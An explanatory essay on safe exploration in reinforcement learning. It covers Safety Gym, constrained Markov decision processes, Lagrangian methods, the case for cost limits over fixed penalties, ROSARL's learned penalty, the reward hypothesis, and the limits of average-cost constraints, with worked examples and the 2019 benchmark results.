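# Safety Gym and the case for constrained reinforcement learning as the formalism for safe exploration

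## Safe exploration and the 2019 proposal to treat it with constraints

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm in the process. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score for the results. In November 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard way to state the problem. They argued that designers should write safety requirements as limits on separate measures of harm, not as part of the score. All three worked at the AI company OpenAI, which on the same day released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing how well learning algorithms score and how well they keep within such limits.

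### Learning by trial and error

Achiam's doctoral dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), defines the basic terms. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates how good or bad the current situation is. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, now usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, J_r(π), which is the average return over very many episodes.

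A typical algorithm repeats two steps. It records what happens as the agent acts under its current policy, then adjusts the network so that actions that led to high return become more likely and those that led to low return become less likely. The algorithm has no information about what an action does until the agent has tried it. An agent with an untrained network acts more or less at random, and one with a half-trained network still has to try unfamiliar actions to find better ones.

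A crash is harmless in a simulator but might injure someone on a factory floor. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a robot arm that learns to assemble widgets and begins by flailing about with people in reach. A barrier, or a switch that cuts the power when someone comes close, would protect people from the arm, but such measures would not work for every system that learns under a wider range of conditions. Ray and colleagues' examples include software that manages a power grid, programs that answer questions about medical emergencies, and recommender systems that might steer people towards extremist material.

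Simulators had made most of reinforcement learning's successes up to 2019 possible. Ray and colleagues expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate well. They granted that techniques for transferring a policy from simulation to reality might soften the problem. They gave reasons for this forecast but no data, and much of the proposal's urgency depends on it, because if all training stays in simulators, harm during training hardly matters and only the finished policy has to be safe. Roboticists were already finding it hard to move beyond simulation. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) noted in *OptLayer* that learning robot movements from scratch was often confined to simulation because real-world training took time, caused collisions and required putting knocked-over obstacles back, and that transferring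 the resulting policies to real machines remained a challenge.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, separate from the reward, and a limit for each. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), is about engineering control in general. It covers problems in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimizes one while keeping the others within bounds.

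For an agent with k cost functions the problem reads:

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i, for i = 1, …, k

Here J_ci(π) is the expected total of the i-th cost over an episode, computed like expected return but with costs in place of rewards. A person chooses the limit d_i. In Safety Gym, the cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe event and 0 on any other step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 in their experiments, so a policy is acceptable if it averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. The solution is the acceptable policy with the highest return, so a policy that averages 26 unsafe steps is rejected even if its return is twice as high.

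The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy that has no unsafe steps in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25 exactly. Ray and colleagues took what they called a broad view of constrained reinforcement learning, which includes stricter constraints from earlier work, such as a limit on the probability that the total cost passes some threshold, a limit on the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes, and a separate limit for every state. Their own experiments use the plain average.

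Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that linear programming finds the exact best policy when a problem is small and its probabilities are known. A robot with a neural-network policy meets neither condition, so researchers have to approximate, most often with the Lagrangian method.

### How the Lagrangian method works

The method puts a price on cost and lets the price move. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, which can be zero or positive. With a single cost function, the algorithm works on the quantity

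L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

and changes the policy so as to raise L while it changes λ so as to lower L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L. If the policy stays under the limit, the bracket is negative and λ drifts down towards zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the procedure as a loop, which in its traditional form runs as follows:

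1. Run the current policy for a batch of steps and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average cost per episode, J_c.
3. Update the price: new λ = max(0, λ + K × (J_c − d)), where K is a small learning rate.
4. Move the policy a small step in the direction that raises J_r − λ × J_c, so that each unit of cost weighs as much as λ units of lost reward.
5. Go back to step 1.

Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, K is 0.01, and the current policy averages 75. The penalty for each unsafe step then rises by 0.5 for the next policy update. If the average later drops to 15, the penalty falls by 0.1. The penalty settles only when the average equals the limit, unless the best policy for the task is already within the limit, in which case the penalty settles at zero.

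OpenAI's announcement explains the same thing with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training, and reckless driving may be profitable if trips pay well enough. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. OpenAI describes this approach as "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

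A known weakness of the method, and an important one for safe exploration, is that λ responds only to violations that have already happened. Step 3 in effect adds up past excess, so λ is still low when the cost first climbs and stays high for some time after the cost has come down. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost overshoot the limit or oscillate around it in a majority of Safety Gym tasks. Proofs that the method arrives at a policy within the limit have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues observe that many policies along the way may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

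### The argument for constraints

Ray and colleagues propose that safety should be specified separately from task performance, and that constraints are the natural way to specify it. Each claim needs its own support, because one could accept the first and reject the second, for instance by keeping two scores and weighing them against each other.

To justify constraints, Ray and colleagues appeal to systems safety, the engineering discipline that deals with hazardous machinery and plant. Engineers in this field reduce harm by keeping a system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. Ray and colleagues cite a textbook on safety-critical systems and NASA's general safety requirements. Real installations do tend to have requirements of this kind. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a data centre whose temperatures and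 pressures must stay below set thresholds, and a robot that must not exceed limits on its joint angles and torques. Such rules set limits rather than specifying how much extra pressure is acceptable for a given gain in output. The analogy is a good reason to use limits, but a weaker reason to place them on an average, since the thresholds Dalal and colleagues describe have to hold at all times.

The rest of the case is against the fixed penalty, an amount that the designer chooses before training and subtracts from the reward for each unsafe event. Mathematically, this is close to the Lagrangian method with λ held constant in step 4 and step 3 removed. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, 2018) lists manual selection of the penalty among the main approaches to constrained problems, next to Lagrange multipliers. Ray and colleagues object to requiring a person to set the penalty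 in advance, for two reasons.

Nobody can compute the right penalty from the desired level of safety. A designer may know that 25 unsafe steps per episode are tolerable, but no formula converts that limit into a penalty of 0.3 or 30, and the only way to learn what a given penalty produces is to train an agent with it. The right penalty also depends on factors unrelated to safety, such as the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying every reward in a task by ten leaves the best policy under a cost limit unchanged but makes the penalty that yields this policy ten times as large.

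Guessing the penalty coefficient can go badly wrong. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. They tried only 1, 5 and 50, so a workable value may well lie between 1 and 5, but a designer would have to find it.

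Pham and colleagues used a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a target without touching an obstacle, and they tried four collision penalties over 15,000 training episodes:

| Penalty per collision | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 20 | Never learned to avoid the obstacle; went straight for the target and sometimes hit the obstacle, which started a new episode |
| 100 | Rewards comparable to those at 200, with twice as many collisions |
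| 200 | Rewards comparable to those at 100, with half as many collisions |
| 1,000 | Fewer collisions, but it stayed near its starting position and ignored further targets |

These results count less heavily against penalties than those of the four-legged robot. Two of the four penalties gave usable behaviour, and Pham and colleagues believed that a designer could eventually find a reward structure that reduces collisions efficiently. But testing each candidate penalty takes a full training run, with all its collisions. That is a nuisance in a simulator, but on a real arm the search for a safe penalty would itself be unsafe. *CSPO* (2026) still lists large or problem-dependent coefficients among the drawbacks of penalty methods, referring to penalties on cost above the limit.

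The Lagrangian method still requires someone to choose K and the starting value of λ. Stooke and colleagues found that both the size of the cost swings and the final return depend on K. Unlike a bad fixed penalty, though, a bad K worsens training without changing the target, which remains the limit the designer set.

Even a perfectly chosen penalty specifies only the policy that learning should end with, so it does not guarantee safety during training. Dalal and colleagues explain that an agent without prior knowledge starts from a random policy and has to violate the constraint enough times for its estimates to reflect the bad results. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their robot arm, which was difficult to make safe without many collisions first.

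The Lagrangian method also has this second fault. Its penalty coefficient starts at zero and rises only after violations, so the agent still learns from violations. Ray and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusions that standard methods without a memory of past experience or a model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events in order to learn about them. They write that formulating safety as constraints resolves both faults when one also manages "to attain constraint-satisfying exploration", and meeting that condition accounts for nearly all of the solution to the second fault. Pham and colleagues and Dalal and colleagues, whom they cite as evidence, both solved the problem differently. Each built a component that checks every action the network proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action before the robot moves. This constrains single steps, and Dalal and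 colleagues explicitly distinguish it from methods that keep a policy within its limits only in expectation.

### What the proposal did not claim

Ray and colleagues argued for a way to state the problem, not for a particular algorithm. They said explicitly that a CMDP alone describes neither how to explore safely nor how to measure whether an agent has done so. Achiam's later work supports treating the choice of formalism and the choice of algorithm as separate questions. In 2017 he had helped develop Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which computes a fresh multiplier at every update to stay within the constraint limit throughout training. On Safety Gym, simpler Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more reliably than CPO. Achiam reports this result in his dissertation, moves on to a modified Lagrangian method, and repeats the 2019 argument for constraints almost word for word.

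"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" relies on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that maximizing the expected sum of one scalar reward can express any goal. It argues that if reward functions can describe any goal, then cost functions, which have the same mathematical form, can describe a vast range of constraints. Its objection to penalties is therefore practical and concerns what designers can know before training. Whether that objection is consistent with the mathematics of penalties is a separate question.

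Their criticism was also narrower than the term "reward shaping" might suggest. Dalal and colleagues use it for penalties on unsafe states, but it more often means extra reward that helps an agent learn the same task faster, and Ray and colleagues did not object to that. Safety Gym itself gives the robot a small bonus for moving towards its goal, on top of the reward for arriving. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose f assigns a number to each state, and the designer adds γf(s′) − f(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. The added terms cancel, leaving a term that depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant. Achiam and colleagues include the derivation in an appendix and credit the result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who published it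 in 1999. Designers add a collision penalty, by contrast, precisely to change which policy is best.

### The alternatives they rejected

Several research groups had defined safety in terms of the return itself. An agent counted as safe if its return never fell from one update to the next, varied little between episodes, stayed above a minimum, or did well on some measure of risk. Ray and colleagues reject all of these definitions because they conflate task performance with safety. For example, a delivery robot might always arrive on time but break a vase on every trip. Its return would be high and perfectly steady, and if the reward did not include broken vases, no statistic of the return would reflect the damage. They do accept measures of risk on a separate cost, which they treat as a kind of constraint.

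Under another definition, based on reversibility, an agent is safe if it never enters a state from which it cannot return, so that it can undo every mistake. Ray and colleagues accept this as a good rule of thumb for some robots, but they think it fails as a general definition because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot built to glue parts together would not be allowed to do so.

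The closest alternative is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which also keeps task and safety separate but tries to improve both. Ray and colleagues concede that their case for separation supports this approach equally well. They argue that constraints fit safety requirements more naturally, because there is generally a saturation point beyond which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit d marks that point, and multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent.

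The weakest step in the argument is the claim that safety saturates, so that reducing the cost further below the limit brings no benefit. This suits the data centre, where a temperature well below the threshold is no better than one just below it, but it suits collisions with people much less, since one fewer is always an improvement. The Lagrangian method builds in the assumption: once the cost is under the limit, the penalty weight falls, and training seeks more return by letting the cost rise back towards the limit. Ray and colleagues do not apply the idea consistently in their own evaluation. Between two agents that both meet the limit and earn the same return, they prefer the one with fewer unsafe steps over the whole of training, and they deliberately count every unsafe step, including those within the limit.

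## Whether a penalty in the reward can replace a constraint

If the reward hypothesis is true, one reward function can express any goal, including finishing a task without hurting anyone. A designer could then put safety into the reward and train with any ordinary algorithm. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) take this view in *ROSARL*. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and that constrained methods add a second signal and a new learning objective when a better reward would be enough. Ray and colleagues had objected that nobody can work out the right penalty in advance, and that even a perfect one leaves training unsafe. Two theorems on the required size of the penalty offer an answer to the first objection.

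### Two theorems in favour of penalties

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that must never enter certain failure states. Some other states already make failure inevitable, as when a car is sliding towards a wall. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can still avoid failure forever. The designer's only change is to subtract a penalty p from the reward when the system fails. The paper proves that some finite p, and every larger one, makes the best policy safe from every state in the kernel, and that this policy also earns the highest return of all policies that never fail. Roughly, this is because rewards are bounded and later ones count for less, so a large enough penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by failing.

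By this result, a designer needs only a large enough penalty and doesn't have to find an exact value. But the proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and the smallest sufficient penalty often cannot be computed. Massiani and colleagues also warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can cause poor exploration in practice. Pham and colleagues' robot arm, which stayed near its starting position when the penalty for a collision was 1,000, may be an example. The theorem applies only to the policy at the end of learning, so it doesn't guarantee safety during learning.

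Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for chance. They study tasks that end when the agent reaches one of several final states, some of them unsafe, and they call a policy safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest time, in expected steps, that any policy which eventually finishes can take to do so. The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending, and it is the smallest such effect over all pairs of policies. If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

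min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

This value is called the Minmax penalty. In the paper's example, every move gives a reward of −1, the goal is two moves from the start, and an unsafe state is one move away. If entering the unsafe state is penalized no more than any other move, the best policy goes straight there because that ends the episode sooner. With D = 2, C = 1 and rewards between −1 and 0, the formula gives −2, the point at which the safe route becomes better.

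The formula is less exact when actions have random outcomes. If each move in the example goes wrong a quarter of the time, C falls to 0.5 and the formula gives −4, but calculating the returns directly shows that a penalty of about −2.3 is enough to make the safer action best. The 2023 paper presented its formula as an exact threshold. In a poster with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claim only that the true threshold lies between two bounds set by D and C. They also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method does so in reasonable time for every large problem. A penalty that is larger than necessary still works, but it slows learning.

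### How ROSARL learns its penalty

Since D and C are hard to measure, the algorithm uses a substitute. Most reinforcement learning programs already estimate the value of each state, meaning the return they expect from there on. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, the latest version of the work, describe an agent that records the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as its penalty. In the 2023 version, the procedure at each step is:

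1. Take an action and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Update the records of the lowest and highest reward and the lowest and highest estimated value.
3. Set the penalty to the lowest value minus the highest, or to the lowest reward if that is lower still.
4. If the next state is unsafe, replace the reward with this penalty.
5. Update the policy as usual.

Learning the penalty adds no settings to tune. In a small grid world with a lava square, the learned penalty grew as the researchers made the agent's actions less reliable, which matches the theory's prediction.

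The main test used a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to a goal past hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added their learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, and compared it with plain TRPO, TRPO with the Lagrangian method, and CPO. The two constrained methods had a cost limit of 0, and each result is an average over 10 random seeds. All three baselines quickly learned to collect reward on risky routes, and their failure rates stayed relatively high. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned lower returns, partly because the task also rewards the robot for moving towards the goal and the safer routes are less direct.

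This is good evidence that a learned penalty can make a robot avoid hazards when one collision ends the task, but weaker evidence against constraints. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that 0 was the best limit they found for the constrained methods. A limit of 25 would have had no effect, since an episode that ends at its first collision has a total cost of at most 1. But a limit of 0 also causes a problem for the Lagrangian method. The average cost can never be below zero, so the method's penalty can rise but never fall. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that when a task requires zero cost, the policy usually stays unsafe while the penalty is small, then becomes too cautious to finish the task once the penalty is large, and has difficulty recovering from that caution. The comparison also lacked a run with a large fixed penalty, so it does not show whether learning the penalty mattered or only the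 penalty's size.

On the original Safety Gym task, where the robot can hit a hazard and carry on, the constrained methods had the usual limit of 25. With the learned penalty, the robot still took fewer unsafe steps than with any baseline, but it struggled to earn reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that their theory does not cover this case, because the unsafe states no longer end the episode.

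### What a fixed fine can and cannot select

An invented example shows what the theorems leave out. A self-driving taxi earns 10 per trip. If it drives fast, it makes 10 trips and has 0.2 collisions an hour; if it drives slowly, it makes 6 trips and has 0.02 collisions. It can also stay parked, earning nothing and hitting nothing. The designer subtracts a fixed fine for each collision, which leaves these hourly earnings:

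| Fine per collision | Fast | Slow | Parked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 58 | 0 | Fast |
| about 222 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 0 | Fast and slow tie |
| 1,000 | −100 | 40 | 0 | Slow |
| 4,000 | −700 | −20 | 0 | Parked |

Driving fast earns the car 40 more an hour than driving slowly but causes 0.18 more collisions, so it is the better choice only if the penalty per collision is below 40 ÷ 0.18, or about 222. If the pay per trip doubles, that threshold rises to about 444, even though the roads are just as dangerous as before. With a penalty above 3,000, the car earns most by staying parked.

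If the designer will accept at most 0.05 collisions an hour, the best policy drives fast one hour in six and slowly the rest of the time, which averages 0.05 collisions and earns about 67 an hour. No fixed fine makes this policy the single best choice. With a fine below 222, the car always drives fast and has four times the permitted number of collisions. With a fine between 222 and 3,000, it always drives slowly and earns nearly 7 an hour less than the limit allows. At the threshold between these ranges, every mixture of the two speeds earns the same after fines, so the right mixture scores no higher than driving fast all the time.

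The theorems are consistent with this because they address a different demand, that failures be as rare as possible. *Safe Value Functions* requires that the car never collide if it can avoid it, so the car parks, and any fine above 3,000 achieves that. ROSARL considers only policies that eventually finish the task, which rules out parking. The safest remaining choice is to drive slowly, and any fine above 222 is enough to produce that if parking is impossible. Neither theorem includes a cost limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the demand never to fail as a limiting case of the CMDP, in which the cost budget is exactly zero or the costs are infinite. A large fixed penalty can replace the constraint in that case, but in general it cannot replace a limit that permits some cost.

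This matters less when the choices are finely graded. A real car can drive at many speeds, and if each further gain in speed adds more collisions than the last, some fixed fine per collision will bring the number of collisions close to almost any limit. The difficulty is then finding that fine, which takes considerable effort.

### Why even the optimal multiplier can fail

The tie in the taxi example reflects a general difference between CMDPs and ordinary Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that makes no random choices, but in some CMDPs, every best policy randomizes. Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning theorist, explained this in a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

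His example has a left state and a right state, a main reward to maximize, and a second reward whose average must be at least 0. Only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right receives 1 on both rewards. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for 0 on both, or move right, for 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four. Always moving from there brings the average second reward to −0.5, which breaks the constraint. Always staying meets the constraint but averages only 0.25 on the main reward. The best policy moves from the left one time in three, which brings the average second reward to exactly 0 and the average main reward to 0.5.

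Fixing the Lagrange multiplier at its optimal value and adding the two rewards together does not reliably solve the constrained problem. In this example the optimal multiplier is 1, so moving right from the left state is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. The combined reward therefore does not favor the correct mixture, and an ordinary algorithm may well return one of the two policies that never randomize. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent known to choose evenly at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only playing evenly leaves an adaptive opponent nothing to exploit. The multiplier likewise has to keep adjusting in response to the agent's policy.

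He also mentions a practical difficulty with constraints, which is that companies may find it hard to defend a product that picks its behaviour at random, for example in autonomous driving. If designers require policies that never randomize, even checking whether any policy meets the limits becomes NP-hard.

### Rewards that change, and states that remember

A reward that changes during training can solve some problems that no fixed reward can. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), by Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind, shows this for a broad class of problems that includes CMDPs. It treats training as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. The average of the policies played over the whole game approaches the solution. In the taxi example, the fine would hover around 222. The car would drive fast whenever the fine was below that and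 slowly whenever it was above, until about one in six hours were fast. The Lagrangian method is a game of this kind. The learner therefore needs only one reward at a time, but something else must keep adjusting that reward in response to a stated limit.

Another option is to change what the agent observes. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) remove the constraint by building it into the state and reshaping the objective, so that any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. The designer still has to state a safety budget. In effect, the agent keeps track of how much of it remains, and its reward can depend on that. This enforces a stricter requirement than the CMDP's, since the limit has to hold with probability one, not just on average.

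A fixed coefficient can also work if it applies only to the excess over the limit. If the taxi company is penalized 300 for each unit by which its average collision rate exceeds 0.05, the one-in-six mixture is the best policy, as it is for any coefficient above 222. But this penalty is not a reward in the usual sense, because it depends on the average and cannot be computed from a single step. It also includes the limit explicitly, so it is another way of writing the constraint.

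### When the reward hypothesis holds

Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). A single reward can represent someone's preferences if they satisfy five conditions. The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two outcomes.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
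- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that small enough odds of it cannot be outweighed.

The fifth, about time, is that placing the same step before two outcomes changes the strength of the preference between them only by a discount factor.

A limit on average cost can violate independence. Under a limit of 0.05 collisions an hour, the designer prefers that the taxi always drive slowly, because always driving fast exceeds the limit. If the taxi instead stays parked four hours in five under both plans, the fast plan averages 0.04 collisions an hour and earns 20, while the slow plan averages 0.004 and earns 12. Both plans now meet the limit, so the designer prefers the fast one, which earns more. No fixed reward over the same states and actions can express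 these preferences.

One can defensibly argue, within decision theory, that such preferences are unreasonable and that a rational designer would set a penalty for collisions and apply it consistently, but the designer would still have to find the right penalty. Ray and colleagues' use of the hypothesis holds either way, because it concerned only what cost functions can describe and does not require a reward to express the limit.

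### Evidence from outside reinforcement learning

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the most direct recent case against fixed penalties. Its main comparison uses a classification task rather than a reinforcement learning experiment. A model had to sort examples into two classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Of 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The Lagrangian method, with the same 20 numbers as its step size, reached the target in 15 cases. Its accuracy in those cases was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty run that met the 70% minimum and came closest to it.

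Ramirez and colleagues concede in a footnote that a finer search might well find a coefficient that works. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much effort the search takes, and the ten-point gap would probably shrink with more attempts. They also report a task in which a network had to drop half of its parameters. Searching over fixed penalties took seven full training runs, whereas an earlier study had solved the same problem in one run with a constrained method.

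Ramirez and colleagues give a problem that no penalty coefficient can solve: minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. Adding c × sin x to the objective puts the minimum at π/2 whenever c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 whenever c is above 1, which is needlessly strict. The right answer lies between these two points, and no value of c produces it. This is worse than the tie in the taxi example, where the right mixture was at least among the best policies. The plain Lagrangian method also fails to converge on this problem, so they needed a damped version, related to the controller that Stooke and colleagues brought to Safety Gym.

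Ramirez and colleagues also make an argument about accountability, which would apply to a robot as much as to a classifier. Raising a stated limit visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a penalty coefficient may relax it just as much but looks like routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, where no clear threshold exists.

### Whether ROSARL is an exception

ROSARL largely avoids these criticisms because the agent learns the penalty from its own value estimates. The designer doesn't have to choose a number in advance, which was Ray and colleagues' complaint, and the penalty grows automatically if the designer multiplies all the task rewards by ten. The method does this without a Lagrange multiplier. The 2023 paper also agrees with Ray and colleagues in part, since it argues that people should not have to specify penalties by hand for every new task.

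Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the learned penalty has no target. It is built from the most extreme values seen so far, so it can grow during training but never shrink, and it pushes the agent towards the fewest possible failures, however much return is lost. A designer who could accept 0.05 collisions an hour cannot specify that limit. The penalty also treats all harms alike. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby and suggest weighting the penalty accordingly in future work, whereas a CMDP can already set a separate limit for each.

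As with the Lagrangian method, the agent still has to enter unsafe states to learn that they are bad. Step 4 of the procedure also requires a signal that identifies unsafe states. In Safety Gym, this is the same yes-or-no signal that constrained methods use as their cost function, so a designer using ROSARL doesn't have to choose a cost limit but still has to define what counts as unsafe.

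## Whether a limit on average cost keeps learning safe

Ray and colleagues set an average limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. A robot can meet that limit and still be unsafe at every step of one episode in 40, if the other 39 have no unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues measure harm during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. A run roughly meets the limit if its cost rate is at most 0.025, which allows 250,000 unsafe steps in a run of 10 million. A robot that collided at every step of its first 250 episodes and never collided again would therefore meet the limit.

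Alex Ray, who co-wrote the proposal with Achiam, made a similar point when he joked in an online discussion that current methods learn not to hit a wall by hitting it millions of times. Achiam also writes that if the cost limit marks a margin before a catastrophe that cannot happen even once, meeting the limit only by the end of training is not enough, which rules out the ordinary Lagrangian method. *SB-TRPO* goes further and rejects any positive cost limit for safety-critical systems, on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

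These complaints concern two different weaknesses, and fixing one does not fix the other. Average cost can stay within the limit even when rare episodes are terrible. And even if the final policy meets the limit, the policies that the robot ran while learning may have broken it many times.

### Safety Gym's tasks and measures

Safety Gym puts a simulated robot in an arena with things it should avoid. The robot can be Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which steers with two independent wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs and 12 controllable joints. Its task is to reach a goal, press the highlighted button, or push a box to a goal. Each pair of robot and task has one level with some unsafe elements and another with many, which makes 18 environments. Nine more have no unsafe elements, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

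The unsafe elements include danger zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot should not press. Their layout changes randomly at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a safe route.

Ray and colleagues track the average return and average cost per episode, which describe the current policy, and the cost rate, which describes the whole training run. They admit that the choice of cost rate is debatable, but argue that a lower rate directly means that fewer unsafe things happened, and that the rate can be compared across runs of different lengths. They also prefer it to measures that count only the cost above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk.

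"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" concedes that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady one is clearly better. A very long run can also have a low cost rate despite a bad start, because the later steps bring down the average. The second problem matters more for safe exploration, since a robot's later good record doesn't undo the injuries it caused in its first week.

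### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues trained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost, along with a Lagrangian version of each and CPO. Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo, with three random seeds per environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1. "Violation" is how far the final policy's average cost exceeds the limit of 25.

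| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

The Lagrangian methods ended close to the limit but lost most of the return. Their training was less safe than their final policies. By the end, TRPO-Lagrangian had removed about 98% of PPO's excess cost, but its cost rate over the whole run was still about a quarter of PPO's. The limit allows part of that remaining cost.

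CPO's result was surprising because Achiam and colleagues had found in 2017 that it enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. At each update, CPO uses recent data to predict how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost, then makes the best change that it predicts will satisfy the limit. Ray and colleagues blame CPO's result on errors in those predictions and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier tests. Their version of CPO left out a learned failure predictor used in 2017, so the two experiments did not test exactly the same algorithm. Ray and colleagues used only three seeds and tuned each method by hand, but CPO exceeded the limit by far more than the Lagrangian methods in every group of environments they reported.

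No constrained method taught Doggo, the quadruped, to walk safely. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. CPO reached 0.552, but its constraint violation was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's, which had no information about cost. PPO and TRPO both learned to walk, so the difficulty was in learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

### Stricter constraints

Ray and colleagues answer the complaint about averages by arguing that a CMDP can also include chance constraints (on the probability of a bad outcome), tail-risk constraints (on the average cost of the worst episodes) and state-wise constraints, which in their strictest form must hold at every step with probability one. Safety Gym provides only a cost for each step, and its users choose the type of constraint and the limit.

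Two hypothetical robots can both average 25 unsafe steps per episode even if robot A has exactly 25 in every episode and robot B has 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest.

| Requirement | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | Met (25) | Met (25) |
| At most a 1% chance of a total cost above 100 | Met (0%) | Broken (2.5%) |
| Average of at most 100 in the worst 5% of episodes | Met (25) | Broken (500) |
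| At most a 5% chance of any unsafe step | Broken (100%) | Met (2.5%) |
| No unsafe step ever | Broken | Broken |

The two robots have the same average cost, but which one ranks as safer depends on the alternative constraint used. Robot A is preferable if unsafe steps cause gradual wear, and Robot B is preferable if a single unsafe step destroys the machine. A designer therefore has to know what kind of harm the cost represents before choosing a constraint.

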